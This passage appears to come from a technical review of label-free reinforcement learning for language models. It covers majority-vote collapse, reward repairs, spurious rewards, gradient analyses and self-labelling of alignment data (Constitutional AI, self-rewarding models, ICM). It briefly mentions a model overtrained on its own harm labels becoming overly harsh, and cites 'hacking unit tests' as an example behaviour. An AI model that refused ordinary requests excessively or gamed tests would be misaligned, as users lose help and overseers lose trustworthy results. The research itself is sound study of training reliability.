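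### Hard questions or too much training

Training on votes can fail because the majority answer is wrong from the start, as it often is on hard or unfamiliar questions. It can also fail because training continues until agreement is no longer related to correctness. Several experiments help separate these causes.

In one experiment, Shafayat and colleagues had the original model vote once on every problem, then trained on those fixed labels. The labels had the same initial errors as in ordinary majority-vote training, yet training stayed stable and reached a similar accuracy. The collapse therefore required not only initial errors but also labels that changed with the model, because a model cannot match fixed labels by giving every problem the same answer. However, the model still learns from the mistakes in the fixed labels.

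In another experiment, they kept the changing labels but trained only on the easiest third of DAPO. Three passes over this third take about 1,090 steps, as many as one pass over the full set and well past the point where accuracy had peaked before. The model did not collapse, and its accuracy was comparable to that of a model trained with the answer key on all of DAPO. This worked whether they chose the easy problems by the original model's accuracy or by its vote share, which requires no labels. Selecting by vote share is a confidence filter, and it delayed collapse by removing the questions on which the model's votes were least reliable. Repeating each problem three times may also have contributed.

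He and colleagues varied the number of problems from 32 to 16,384 while keeping training at 600 steps of 32 problems each. The model therefore saw each problem 600 times in the smallest set, but most problems only once in the largest. Training collapsed with 512 or more problems but not with 128 or fewer, and the results for 32 and for 512 problems were each consistent across all three repetitions. Since every run had the same number of steps, that number alone cannot explain the collapse.

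Shafayat and colleagues suggest that a model trained on a small set soon gives a unanimous answer to every problem, after which the reward no longer changes it. A large set keeps supplying problems on which the model's solutions disagree, and the easiest way to make them agree may be to learn a habit that works for every problem. According to He and colleagues, training on few problems may change the model only locally. After 600 steps on 32 problems, the model had diverged from the original about half as much as after training on 512 problems.

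A small set does not protect a model that finds nearly all the questions too hard. Wang and colleagues trained five models on each of six test sets, without labels, and reported accuracy at the end of training instead of at its peak. These are some of their results:

| Test set and model | Before training | Majority-vote reward | Entropy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (30 problems), Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.8% | collapsed | collapsed |
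| AIME 2025, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.3% | collapsed | collapsed |
| AIME 2025, Qwen2.5-7B | 6.1% | 17.4% | 16.7% |
| MATH-500 (500 problems), Qwen2.5-1.5B | 50.7% | 62.3% | 55.7% |
| MMLU-Pro maths (1,351 questions), Qwen2.5-1.5B | 39.5% | 10.9% | 5.2% |
| MMLU-Pro maths, Qwen2.5-7B | 72.4% | 76.1% | collapsed |

The two models that started below 1% on AIME 2025 collapsed with either reward, although the set has only 30 problems. Training on the same set improved a stronger model. With the majority-vote reward, the 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 39.5% to about the level of guessing on MMLU-Pro, a much larger set of ten-option questions. Across all 30 combinations of model and test set, the entropy reward led to collapse 11 times and the majority-vote reward three times. The limits of 128 and 512 problems that He and colleagues found are therefore specific to their model, data and reward.

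These experiments mostly varied question difficulty, not how unfamiliar the subject was. A shift to an unfamiliar subject could cause the same failure if it made most of the initial majority answers wrong. Early stopping can help when accuracy rises before it falls, but not when the majority answers are wrong from the first step.

### What the training changes on each question

He et al. also trained a model separately on each of 25 maths problems, using trajectory-level entropy as the reward. On 22 of them, training only made the model more certain of its initial answer, right or wrong. On the other three, two wrong answers became right and one right answer became wrong. These single-problem results fit the theory that intrinsic rewards sharpen a model's existing preferences.

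Training on many questions together can do more than move the model toward its original majority answer on each one. In test-time reinforcement learning on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 68.1% accuracy with a single solution, compared with 50.8% for a vote among 1,024 solutions from the original model. If training had only moved each question to its original majority answer, accuracy could not have risen much above 50.8%. Training must have changed some majority answers to correct ones, presumably because training on one problem affected the model's answers to others. He and colleagues even saw gains on other tests after training on 32 problems whose majority answers were almost all wrong.

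Such gains can hide losses on individual questions. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) followed each problem through training. Overall, they classified 44.5% of problems as solvable before training and still solved afterwards, 21.6% as degraded and 0.7% as newly learned. The share of degraded problems depended strongly on the model. On MATH-500, it was 53.8% for Llama-3.2-3B, 13.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.8% for Qwen3-4B.

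Lin and colleagues' figure for Llama is hard to reconcile with their other results. The degraded problems lost 63 percentage points of accuracy on average, and the only group that gained was the 0.2% of newly learned problems. Overall accuracy should therefore have fallen by about 34 points, but they report that it rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. The two measurements may come from different stages of training. They also put the degraded share at over 60% elsewhere, so the exact size of the loss is uncertain.

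### How a correct minority answer disappears

Early in training, a correct answer may win some votes and lose others. Lin and colleagues call this period the correct-answer extinction window, because the correct answer can still recover during it but rarely does afterwards. On the MATH-500 problems that Llama-3.2-3B eventually got wrong, the correct answer won about 58% of the votes at the start of training but almost none by the last third. Each vote for a wrong answer makes correct solutions rarer, and once the model stops producing them, later votes cannot reward them.

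Lin and colleagues propose using the flip rate, the share of problems whose majority answer changes from one step to the next, as a warning that needs no labels. In their experiments, the flip rate rose while answers were still competing and fell before accuracy did. For Llama on MATH-500, the correct answer made up 41.1% of samples while the flip rate was high and 3.3% after the rate fell. But the flip rate also falls when a model settles on correct answers, so it can show a developer when the answers are becoming fixed but not whether they are right.

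Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, went further and predicted before training which answer would win. They studied multiple-choice questions on which the model gives only a letter, so that its probabilities for the possible answers are known exactly. On such a question, training is a race between the two most likely answers. Chance can put either one ahead in the first few votes, and whichever gains a clear lead then keeps it. If the steps are small, the probability that the runner-up wins is approximately

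$$P(\text{runner-up wins})\approx 1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{g+B}{s\sqrt{\eta}}\right)$$

Here $g$ is the initial gap between the two answers' log-probabilities, and $\eta$ is the effective step size. The constant $s$ measures the accumulated noise of the votes, and $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The term $B$ is the effect of the parameters that the answers share, and is zero if they share none.

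In one simulation without shared parameters, the runner-up won 30% of the time. According to the formula, quartering the step size would double the fraction inside the brackets and reduce the runner-up's chance of winning to about 15%. A smaller step size helps only if the initial leader is correct. Of the 500 questions that Hwang and colleagues chose for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 113 had a wrong leader and a correct runner-up.

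When training lowers the probabilities of the unpopular options, it also lowers the probability of whichever of the two leading options depends on similar parameters. This can make the option that starts second the likely winner. Hwang and colleagues measured these dependencies before training and used them to simulate the training. For three models from two families, the simulations predicted the winner better than a statistical model fitted to the actual outcomes. A version of the formula that ignored the dependencies did badly and needed its step size multiplied by 12 to 40 to fit.

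When the model trained on many questions together, the outcome depended less on which answer led at the start. In sets of 64 questions, the initial leader won 68% of the time (the simulation predicted 67%), compared with 83% without sharing. In the sets that Hwang and colleagues continued training for 300 steps, all 1,792 answers that had reached 95% probability stayed ahead.

These predictions are about which answer will win, not whether it is correct. They could help a developer spend a small labelling budget on the questions whose outcome is still open. Hwang and colleagues did not test worked solutions, where many different texts lead to the same answer, and they left out common parts of reinforcement learning such as the penalty for moving away from the original model.

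### Stopping before the collapse

If accuracy rises before it falls, the simplest remedy is to stop training near the peak. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems with known answers, and measured accuracy on them during training. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on this set as on the competition sets, so a small labelled sample was enough to choose a good stopping point for all of them.

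This worked because the collapse affected every maths set at about the same time. A labelled sample from familiar data could miss an earlier decline on an unfamiliar subject, much as the tests at the original hospitals missed the failure of FixMatch at a new one. The developer would also need some labelled examples from the new subject.

Agreement alone cannot replace these labels. When He and colleagues trained on 32 problems, agreement rose to nearly 100% and real accuracy remained high, but when they trained on large sets, agreement rose to similar levels even though the model collapsed. Shafayat and colleagues observed a sudden increase in divergence from the original model, which may be a better warning and requires no labels, although a developer would still have to decide how large an increase is too large.

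He and colleagues also found a use for the collapse. They trained seven models on majority votes and recorded the step at which reward accuracy fell below 1%. Reward accuracy is the share of solutions that receive the same reward from the vote as they would from the answer key. They compared this "model collapse step" with how much each model gained on AIME 2024 from ordinary training with an answer key:

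| Model | Collapse step | Gain from answer-key training (points) |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | 34 | 0.4 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 40 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 160 | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 221 | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 245 | 6.7 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 280 | 7.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 383 | 17.1 |

Models that collapsed later gained more from answer-key training. The step at which a model collapsed predicted its gains better than a common alternative, which compares the model's accuracy on one attempt with its chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts. With settings chosen to speed up the collapse, finding that step took less than a fifth as many generated tokens as answer-key training. A developer could use this test to choose which model to train, although seven models and one competition set are limited evidence.

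He and colleagues say the test needs no correct answers, but their definition of reward accuracy uses them. Finding the collapse step by this definition therefore requires labels, even though the training doesn't. A small labelled sample might be enough, because reward accuracy falls so far.

### Repairs to the reward

Other methods try to keep training useful for longer by changing how much the model learns from each vote. Lin and colleagues built theirs, TTRL-Guard, around the flip rate. While a problem's majority answer keeps changing, the method reduces the reward for agreeing with it and gives a small reward to any other answer with at least a quarter of the votes. If a problem that was once contested later settles on one answer with high agreement, the method skips some of the updates on it. These are the average accuracies on four maths sets:

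| Model | Before training | Majority-vote reward | TTRL-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 17.3% | 24.1% | 29.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.3% | 42.3% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.3% | 57.6% | 59.7% |

TTRL-Guard gives minority answers more time to recover, including wrong ones. It can't help a correct answer that appears in only 5% of samples. Lin and colleagues found it most effective when a model's initial accuracy was between about 30% and 70%, and they warn that settings chosen for one dataset may do harm on another.

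Wang and colleagues designed PC-Dr.DPO to limit the damage from sampling noise, not to correct wrong majorities. The method forms pairs of solutions, one with the answer it has selected as the pseudo-label and one with a different answer, and trains the model to prefer the first. Let $\nu_i$ be the probability with which the model already prefers the selected solution in pair $i$. Among the pairs for one question, the weight of each is

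$$w_i=\frac{\nu_i^{1/\beta}}{\sum_k \nu_k^{1/\beta}},\qquad \beta=\beta_{\text{base}}\times\text{vote share of the most common answer}$$

Suppose $\beta_{\text{base}}$ is 1 and a question has two pairs, with $\nu$ equal to 0.8 and 0.5. If the vote is nearly unanimous, the weights are about 62% and 38%. If the leading answer has only half the votes, the weights are 72% and 28%. A weak majority shifts weight towards pairs that the model already ranks in the order the label requires. Those pairs change the model less, so an unreliable vote has a smaller effect.

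PC-Dr.DPO also stores the solutions to a question when they first become unanimous. If a later vote contradicts them, the model trains on the stored solutions. Without this memory, Llama's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 58.4% to 56.3%. The memory can also preserve a wrong answer if the solutions all agreed on it.

Wang and colleagues report that PC-Dr.DPO matched or beat the best of three other methods in 24 of 30 combinations of model and test set. It was strictly better in 18 of those 24 and tied in four. Every method collapsed in the other two, which were the two cases where the model had started below 1% on AIME 2025. PC-Dr.DPO did prevent the failure of Qwen2.5-1.5B on MMLU-Pro maths, where it reached 45.3%, compared with 10.9% for ordinary majority-vote training.

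Two methods from 2025, RESTRAIN and RLER, address overconfidence in other ways. RESTRAIN learns from all the sampled answers instead of only the most common one, and penalises overconfident solutions and questions with little agreement. This reduces the influence of weak majorities, but a wrong answer that nearly every sample shares still looks reliable. RLER (reinforcement learning with ensembled rewards) combines the judgements of several models, so that one model's confidence in its own mistakes has less influence. It can correct a wrong majority in one model if the others disagree with it, but not a mistake that all the models make.

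## Why training on wrong labels sometimes helps

A model can become more accurate than its original majority votes, as Qwen2.5-Math-7B did on AIME 2024, apparently because training on some questions corrects its answers to others. If correct labels can outweigh wrong ones like this, the fraction of kept labels that are correct matters less than how the errors combine.

### Low precision can still give a useful update

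When the majority-vote label is wrong, many of the rewards based on it can still be correct. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in reward checks, cites a training run in which only 37% of the initial majority labels were correct but 92% of the rewards were. Suppose three of a model's ten solutions reach the same wrong answer, one reaches the right answer, and the other six each reach a different wrong answer. The vote picks a wrong label, but those six solutions still correctly get no reward. In such cases, the share of correct rewards makes the rewards look better than they are, because every solution that is rewarded is wrong.

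There is a stronger argument against relying on precision. In the confident-errors case from the second section, the filter passed half of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones, and precision was 42%. Suppose that an answer's chance of passing depends only on whether it is correct. Let $u(y)$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $a$ be the model's accuracy on a question. One pass of training on exact samples that pass the filter then moves the parameters, on average, in the direction

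$$\sum_y p_\theta(y)\,\big[f+(r-f)\,u(y)\big]\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y)=(r-f)\,\nabla_\theta a$$

The term with $f$ alone vanishes for the same reason that training on unfiltered samples has no effect on average. Since $r-f$ is 0.2, the average update is a fifth as strong as with a perfect filter, but it still raises accuracy even though most of the training labels are wrong.

The assumption is hard to meet because real filters pass some wrong answers far more often than others. Random errors come closest to meeting it. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, which also makes $r-f$ equal to 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed.

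### A weaker copy of the correct update

Majority-vote errors are not random, since they follow the model's own mistakes. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argue that they can cancel out anyway. Each question contributes a gradient, a direction in which to change the model's parameters, and training adds up the gradients of a whole batch. Wilson and colleagues split the resulting update into two parts:

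$$G_{\text{vote}}=(1-\beta)\,G_{\text{key}}+E_\perp$$

Here $G_{\text{key}}$ is the update that the answer key would give on the same solutions. The number $\beta$ measures shrinkage, which acts like a smaller step size. The remainder $E_\perp$, which is perpendicular to $G_{\text{key}}$, is misdirection.

If 64 questions produce errors of equal size in unrelated directions, their sum is about 8 times the size of a single error, because the length of such a sum grows with the square root of the number of terms. Averaging over the batch therefore leaves an error about one eighth the size of a single one. If all 64 errors point the same way, averaging doesn't reduce them.

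For a batch of $B$ questions, a share $\varepsilon$ of which have wrong labels, the size $R$ of the misdirection relative to the correct update satisfies

$$R^2=\varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g}$$

The typical sizes of one question's error and correct gradient are $s_e$ and $s_g$. $\rho_e$ measures how closely the errors align across questions, and $\rho_g$ measures the same for the correct gradients. If 40% of labels are wrong, $s_e = s_g$, $\rho_g = 0.02$ and the errors are unrelated ($\rho_e = 0$), misdirection is 26% of the correct update for 256 questions and 14% for 1,024. If the errors instead align as closely as the correct gradients do ($\rho_e = 0.02$), misdirection is 45% for 256 questions and 41% for 1,024, and no batch size brings it below 40%.

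### Gradient measurements on five models

Wilson and colleagues drew 16 solutions to each maths problem, computed a gradient for every solution, and combined the same gradients using either majority-vote or answer-key rewards. Even two answer-key updates differ when they come from different problems. They therefore split the problems into halves and compared directions across the halves, using the cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones:

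| Model | Answer key against answer key | Vote against answer key | Estimate for unlimited problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 |

The last column corrects for the noise from sampling a limited number of problems. Its values can slightly exceed 1 because of sampling error, and the margin of error includes 1 for every model. In these measurements, the vote and the answer key push the model in the same direction on average.

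In batches of 64 to 128 problems, a wrong label had little effect on the model's answer to its own problem, because that problem's gradient caused less than 1% of the change in the model's output on it. In one batch, the majority answer was wrong for 76 problems, and Wilson and colleagues estimate that the combined update still raised the model's accuracy on 82% of them. When He and colleagues trained on one problem at a time, no other problems could outweigh a wrong label, and training mostly reinforced the model's initial answer.

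The table leaves out problems where every solution gets the same reward from the answer key, usually because all 16 are wrong. For Qwen3-4B-Base, this excluded 92 of 256. Including them left the estimate for unlimited problems at 0.985, still within error of 1, but raised misdirection in the actual batch from 43% to 75% of the correct update. A shift to harder questions would produce more problems that the model never solves, and training on the vote would still include them.

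Wilson and colleagues also corrupted the answer-key rewards of Qwen3-1.7B-Base in two ways. One reversed rewards at random. The other reversed the same share by a shared rule, taking rewards from the longest correct solutions and giving them to the shortest wrong ones. The table shows the estimated cosine with the correct update:

| Share of rewards reversed | At random | By the shared rule |
|---|---|---|
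| 10% | 1.003 | 0.773 |
| 20% | 1.011 | 0.287 |
| 30% | 1.036 | −0.129 |

Randomly reversing up to 30% of the labels left the direction of the update intact, while errors that followed a shared rule turned it slightly away from the correct direction. The number of errors was almost the same in both cases.

Rewards based on certainty did somewhat worse than majority votes. On the same model, choosing the label by self-certainty gave a cosine of 0.975, and rewarding self-certainty directly gave 0.969 after a correction for solution length. On the two Llama models, the direct reward gave only 0.79 and 0.76. Wilson and colleagues attribute such shortfalls to a preference for confident answers that recurs on every question. Their argument for tolerating wrong labels is therefore stronger for majority votes than for filters based on the model's probabilities.

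### Where the answer key still wins

Training on majority votes produced a worse model than training on the answer key, even though the updates at each step were similar. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same problems, using votes as labels in one run and the answer key in the other. After 20 steps, the accuracy of a single solution on MATH-500 had risen by 23.7 points with votes and 26.2 with the answer key. Majority-vote training mostly made single solutions more like the vote. The accuracy of a 64-sample vote rose only from 74.7% to 77.2% with votes, compared with 84.5% with the answer key.

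After training, the majority answer became correct on 13 of the 66 hard test problems where it had been wrong, about three times the rate expected from resampling. It became wrong on only 3 of the 68 problems where it had been correct. Almost none of these problems were in the training set, so the corrections came from training on other problems.

Errors from different steps also pointed in slightly similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.03 compared with 0.001 for a random reward, so they accumulated faster than unrelated errors would. The runs lasted only 26 steps, whereas intrinsic rewards often collapse after hundreds.

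Keeping errors scattered may conflict with keeping training stable. Wilson and colleagues found that labels from the original model were nearly as accurate as fresh votes (33% correct against 35%) but produced only 63% of the correct update, while fresh votes produced 98%. Yet fixed labels prevented collapse in longer experiments by Shafayat and colleagues.

### Gains from almost wholly wrong majorities

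In a more extreme test, He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on its own votes for 32 problems. They chose problems on which the original model's vote was wrong but had more than 40% of the samples behind it. One or two votes matched the answer key early in training, and none did after 100 steps. Accuracy on two other competition sets still rose, by at most a few points.

Errors cancelling out can't fully explain this gain, because there were almost no correct labels to outweigh the wrong ones. He and colleagues expect small training sets to cause only local changes, which would explain why the training did no harm elsewhere, but not why it helped.

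In a related experiment, the model was trained on six problems, one at a time, with rewards that mostly went to wrong solutions, and its answers to two other problems went from wrong to right. Training directly on those two had also corrected its answers, because its most confident solutions to them were usually correct. The training may have made the model more certain in general, which helps on problems where its most confident solution is already right. The same effect would do harm after a shift that makes confident solutions wrong.

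### Spurious rewards

Some models improve even when the reward contains no information about correctness. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five rewards and measured the gain on MATH-500:

| What earned a reward | Gain (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The original model's majority answer | 27.1 |
| A majority answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
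| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

They trace part of the effect to the model's habit of writing Python code in its solutions without running it. The original model did this in 65% of its solutions, and training with spurious rewards raised the share to over 90%. Solutions with code were right 60.9% of the time, and those without code were right 28.0% of the time. At those rates, raising the share of code from 65% to 90% would lift accuracy from 49% to 58%. That is less than half of the gain from coin-toss rewards, so other changes must have contributed.

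Shao and colleagues attribute the gain from random rewards to clipping, a rule that limits how much one update can change a token's probability. With a typical limit of 20%, a token with a 1% probability can rise only to 1.2%, while one at 90% can rise to 100%. Random rewards can therefore strengthen habits that are already common, which raises accuracy if those habits are useful.

The result depends heavily on the model. Llama and OLMo models usually gained little from spurious rewards or became worse. Even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, spurious rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and 4.5 points on AIME 2025, whose problems were written after the model's training data was collected. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that the Qwen2.5 models had seen some of the older test problems. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest of 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when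 given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

Contamination may not be the only reason spurious rewards help, and *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) proposes a mechanism that doesn't depend on it. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), random rewards affected an OLMo-2 model very differently depending on whether meaningless training text came with an instruction to solve a maths problem. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern, so even a prompt can bring out useful behaviour for random updates to reinforce.

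Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rechecked the "wrong" labels that Shao and colleagues had used and removed 16.4% of the data, mainly because the original check had missed labels that were correct. Training on the remaining wrong labels gave accuracy 8.5 to 10 points lower than training on correct ones, and no better than rewarding the answer format alone. The resulting model was more accurate than the original model on a single attempt, but it solved fewer problems when both had several attempts at each.

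These results show that a gain after training on wrong labels is weak evidence that the labels taught the model anything. They don't contradict Wilson et al., whose batches contained many correct labels. He et al. did not compare their wrong-majority run with a format reward, so their gain could have a similar cause.

### Scattered and shared errors after a shift

The effect of a distribution shift on a confidence filter depends mainly on whether the shift produces scattered errors or one shared error. Suppose a model trains on 64 unfamiliar questions and only 24 of its labels are correct, a precision of 38%. For simplicity, assume each correct label adds one unit to the correct update, and each wrong label adds one unit perpendicular to the correct update.

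Errors are scattered when, for example, the model answers hard maths problems and drops a minus sign in one, miscounts the cases in another and misremembers a formula in a third. The 40 errors add up to about 6.3 units, against 24 in the correct direction, so the update is 15 degrees off. Doubling the batch reduces the angle to 11 degrees.

Errors can also share a cause. For example, a model that learned to read the month first will usually read 03/04 as 4 March instead of 3 April in documents from a country that writes the day first. All 40 errors reinforce the same habit, so they add up to 40 units and the update is 59 degrees off, however large the batch. Training also makes the model more likely to misread dates in other documents.

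Concept shift tends to produce shared errors, because one changed rule affects many cases. Label shift can too, as in the hospital example, where every false "sick" label strengthens the same link between symptom and disease. A bias in a model's moral judgements could likewise recur throughout the alignment data it labels.

A confidence filter can raise precision and still make the direction of the update worse. Suppose 30 of the 40 wrong labels are scattered and 10 share a cause, and the update is 25 degrees off. A filter then removes 25 of the scattered errors and 4 correct labels, but keeps all 10 shared errors because the model is confident in them. Precision rises from 38% to 57%, but the error in the update's direction grows from 25 to 27 degrees.

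No study appears to have measured directly whether errors become more aligned under distribution shift. Wilson and colleagues took all their gradients from one collection of maths problems. They predict that majority votes will fail on widely shared misconceptions, but did not test this. Repeating their measurement on new data would require correct answers, because the error is the difference between the update from the majority vote and the update from the answer key. They used between 151 and 636 problems per model. A developer with fewer labels could read a few dozen wrong answers and look for a common cause, but might miss a pattern such as a preference for short solutions.

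## Tests on alignment data

A developer has to know which answers are wrong before looking for a common cause of the errors. That is harder with alignment data, the examples that train a model to tell the truth, avoid harm and follow people's preferences. Anyone with the answer key can check a maths problem, but whether a reply is harmful, or which of two replies is better, depends partly on judgement. Developers often leave that judgement to a model.

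### How models label harm and quality

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, replaced human labels for harm, but not those for helpfulness, with a model's own judgements, guided by 16 written principles. In the first stage, a model answers requests meant to provoke harmful replies, criticises each answer according to a randomly chosen principle, and rewrites it. The researchers then fine-tune a model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each request, and a feedback model answers a multiple-choice question about which is less harmful. Its probabilities for the two options become the label. The researchers train a preference model on these labels and use its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning.

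Using the feedback model's probabilities as labels keeps every comparison, unlike a confidence filter, but gives a label of 55% less effect than one of 95%. Bai and colleagues found that this worked much better than rounding the probabilities to 0 or 1. They suspect calibration is the reason, since the feedback model was reasonably well calibrated on a set of comparisons they had written.

When the feedback model reasoned before answering, its probabilities moved close to 0 or 1 and were no longer well calibrated. Limiting them to between 40% and 60% gave better results. In a standard preference model, the difference between two scores is the log-odds that one answer is better, so changing a label from 99% to 60% cuts the target difference from 4.6 to 0.4. A filter that kept only confident labels would have removed few of them, because nearly all were confident.

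Crowdworkers judged the resulting model less harmful than equally helpful models trained on human labels for harm. Part of this advantage may come from a change in instructions. Earlier crowdworkers had tended to reward evasive replies, but those who judged the final models were told to prefer replies that explained any objection. With too much training, the model became overly harsh or added stock reassurances to most of its replies. Anthropic, which developed the method, wrote in January 2026 that its model Claude uses a newer constitution to create training data, including rankings of possible responses.

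In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues used the same model to write and judge replies. Their 70-billion-parameter model wrote four replies to each prompt and rated each from 0 to 5 for qualities such as relevance and clarity. Training then made it prefer the highest-rated reply to the lowest-rated one, and the new model repeated the process. They compared the model's ratings with human rankings at each stage:

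| Training so far | Agreement with people on which of two replies is better | Replies rated 5 that people ranked highest |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written answers | 65.1% | 39.6% |
| Also ratings checked against human rankings | 78.7% | 41.5% |
| One round of self-rewarding | 80.4% | 44.3% |
| Two rounds of self-rewarding | 81.7% | 43.2% |

The human rankings raised agreement by 13.6 points, and two rounds of self-rewarding added only 3.0. The last column comes closest to measuring a confidence filter's precision, because it covers only the replies with the top rating. Each prompt had 2.85 ranked replies on average, so a randomly chosen reply would be the highest-ranked about 35% of the time. Replies with the top rating were the highest-ranked only modestly more often than that, and the second round of self-rewarding did not improve the rate.

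GPT-4 and human judges preferred the later versions of the model, but the replies had also more than doubled in length, which Yuan, Pang and colleagues say may have contributed to the preference. They did not evaluate safety. Fu and colleagues prove a guarantee for repeated self-rewarding, but it doesn't cover the accuracy of such ratings.

### Internal Coherence Maximization

Unsupervised elicitation tries to bring out what a pretrained model already represents, such as whether a claim is true, without any labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, propose a method called Internal Coherence Maximization, or ICM. It looks for a set of labels that the model can predict from one another and that don't contradict each other. For a labelled dataset $D$, the score is

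$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i\mid x_i,\ \text{all the other labelled examples}\big)-I(D)$$

Here $P_\theta$ is the model's probability for the label $y_i$ of example $x_i$, $I(D)$ counts contradictory labels, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. Checking every possible set of labels would take too long, so ICM searches step by step:

1. It labels a few examples at random, usually eight, and resolves any contradictions.
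2. It picks another example and gives it the label the model finds most likely in light of the existing labels.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, it tries the consistent combinations and chooses the one with the highest score.
4. It keeps the change if the score rises. If the score falls by an amount $\Delta$, it keeps the change with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$, where the temperature $T$ falls during the search.

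The search can return to earlier examples and correct their labels. Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with claims such as "honesty is more harmless than lying" and "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests", and their reverses. A claim and its reverse can't both be true. Of the label sets that satisfy this rule, the one that favours both honesty and correct code is the most predictable to the model, because both labels fit its concept of harmlessness.

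ICM keeps low-confidence examples but chooses labels by the model's confidence in the whole set. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) treats ICM, debate between models and repeated pseudo-labelling as related ways of making a model's outputs more likely as a group.

Wen and colleagues trained Llama models on labels from three sources and measured accuracy on separate examples:

| Task | Benchmark or human labels | GPT-4o's majority answers | ICM |
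|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? (GSM8K) | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 80.5% | 77.0% | 79.7% |

ICM came within about a point of the accuracy reached with correct labels on the three tasks that had them. On Alpaca, where each training label was one person's judgement, ICM did better than the human labels. The Alpaca test labels were majority votes among four people, so accuracy on that task means agreement with that group. Human annotators labelled only about 60% of the blog posts correctly.

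In a larger test, Wen and colleagues used ICM to label 5,000 pairs of replies, trained a reward model on them, and used that model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored as well as one trained with production-quality human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code. However, the scores came from another Claude reward model. *One Bias After Another* (2026) warns that a reward model can favour the style of its own base model regardless of quality, so a Claude reward model may have scored some of the replies too highly.

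ICM's labeling errors did less harm than random ones. When Wen and colleagues replaced ICM's labels with equally accurate labels whose errors were random, Llama models that saw the labels as examples in the prompt did substantially worse. In Wilson and colleagues' gradient measurements, however, the more damaging errors followed a shared rule about solution length. ICM's errors presumably came from a concept close to the intended one. Errors with a common source may therefore be tolerable only when the model's concept nearly matches the developer's.

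Wen and colleagues also designed a task to make ICM fail. They used a model to generate pairs of poems in which only one poem mentioned the sun, and they defined that poem as the better one. They gave ICM only the question of which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model's judgments of poem quality don't depend on whether a poem mentions the sun. A developer's real preferences could be just as unusual. The labels might still predict one another well in that case, because they would follow the model's own standard of quality.

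### When another feature stands out more than truth

The benchmarks in these tests were favourable to unsupervised methods. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, point out that such datasets often have balanced labels, clear answers and no feature that stands out more than truth. They built datasets without these advantages and tested several kinds of method on Llama 3.1 models:

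- Prompting, including a bootstrapped version in which the model's labels from one round serve as examples for the next.
- Unsupervised probes, which look for a direction in the model's internal state that separates a claim marked true from the same claim marked false. One of these, contrast-consistent search, prefers directions that give confident and opposite scores to the two versions.
- Easy-to-hard generalization, which trains a probe on labelled easy examples, here comparisons of two numbers, and applies it to the harder task.
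- Ensembles of many probes, and combinations of labelled easy examples with unsupervised methods.

They did not test ICM or any method that fine-tunes the model, but they did test bootstrapped prompting, which takes less compute. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, by Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, had compared this method with ICM. According to Canavan and colleagues, the labels from bootstrapped prompting were about as accurate as ICM's.

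In one test, the model had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a maths problem. Canavan and colleagues added a sentence in which a professor agreed with one of the two, chosen at random. This cut the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Unusual punctuation in one of the solutions changed most results by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's agreement stood out more in the model's representations, so unsupervised methods were more likely to detect it instead of correctness.

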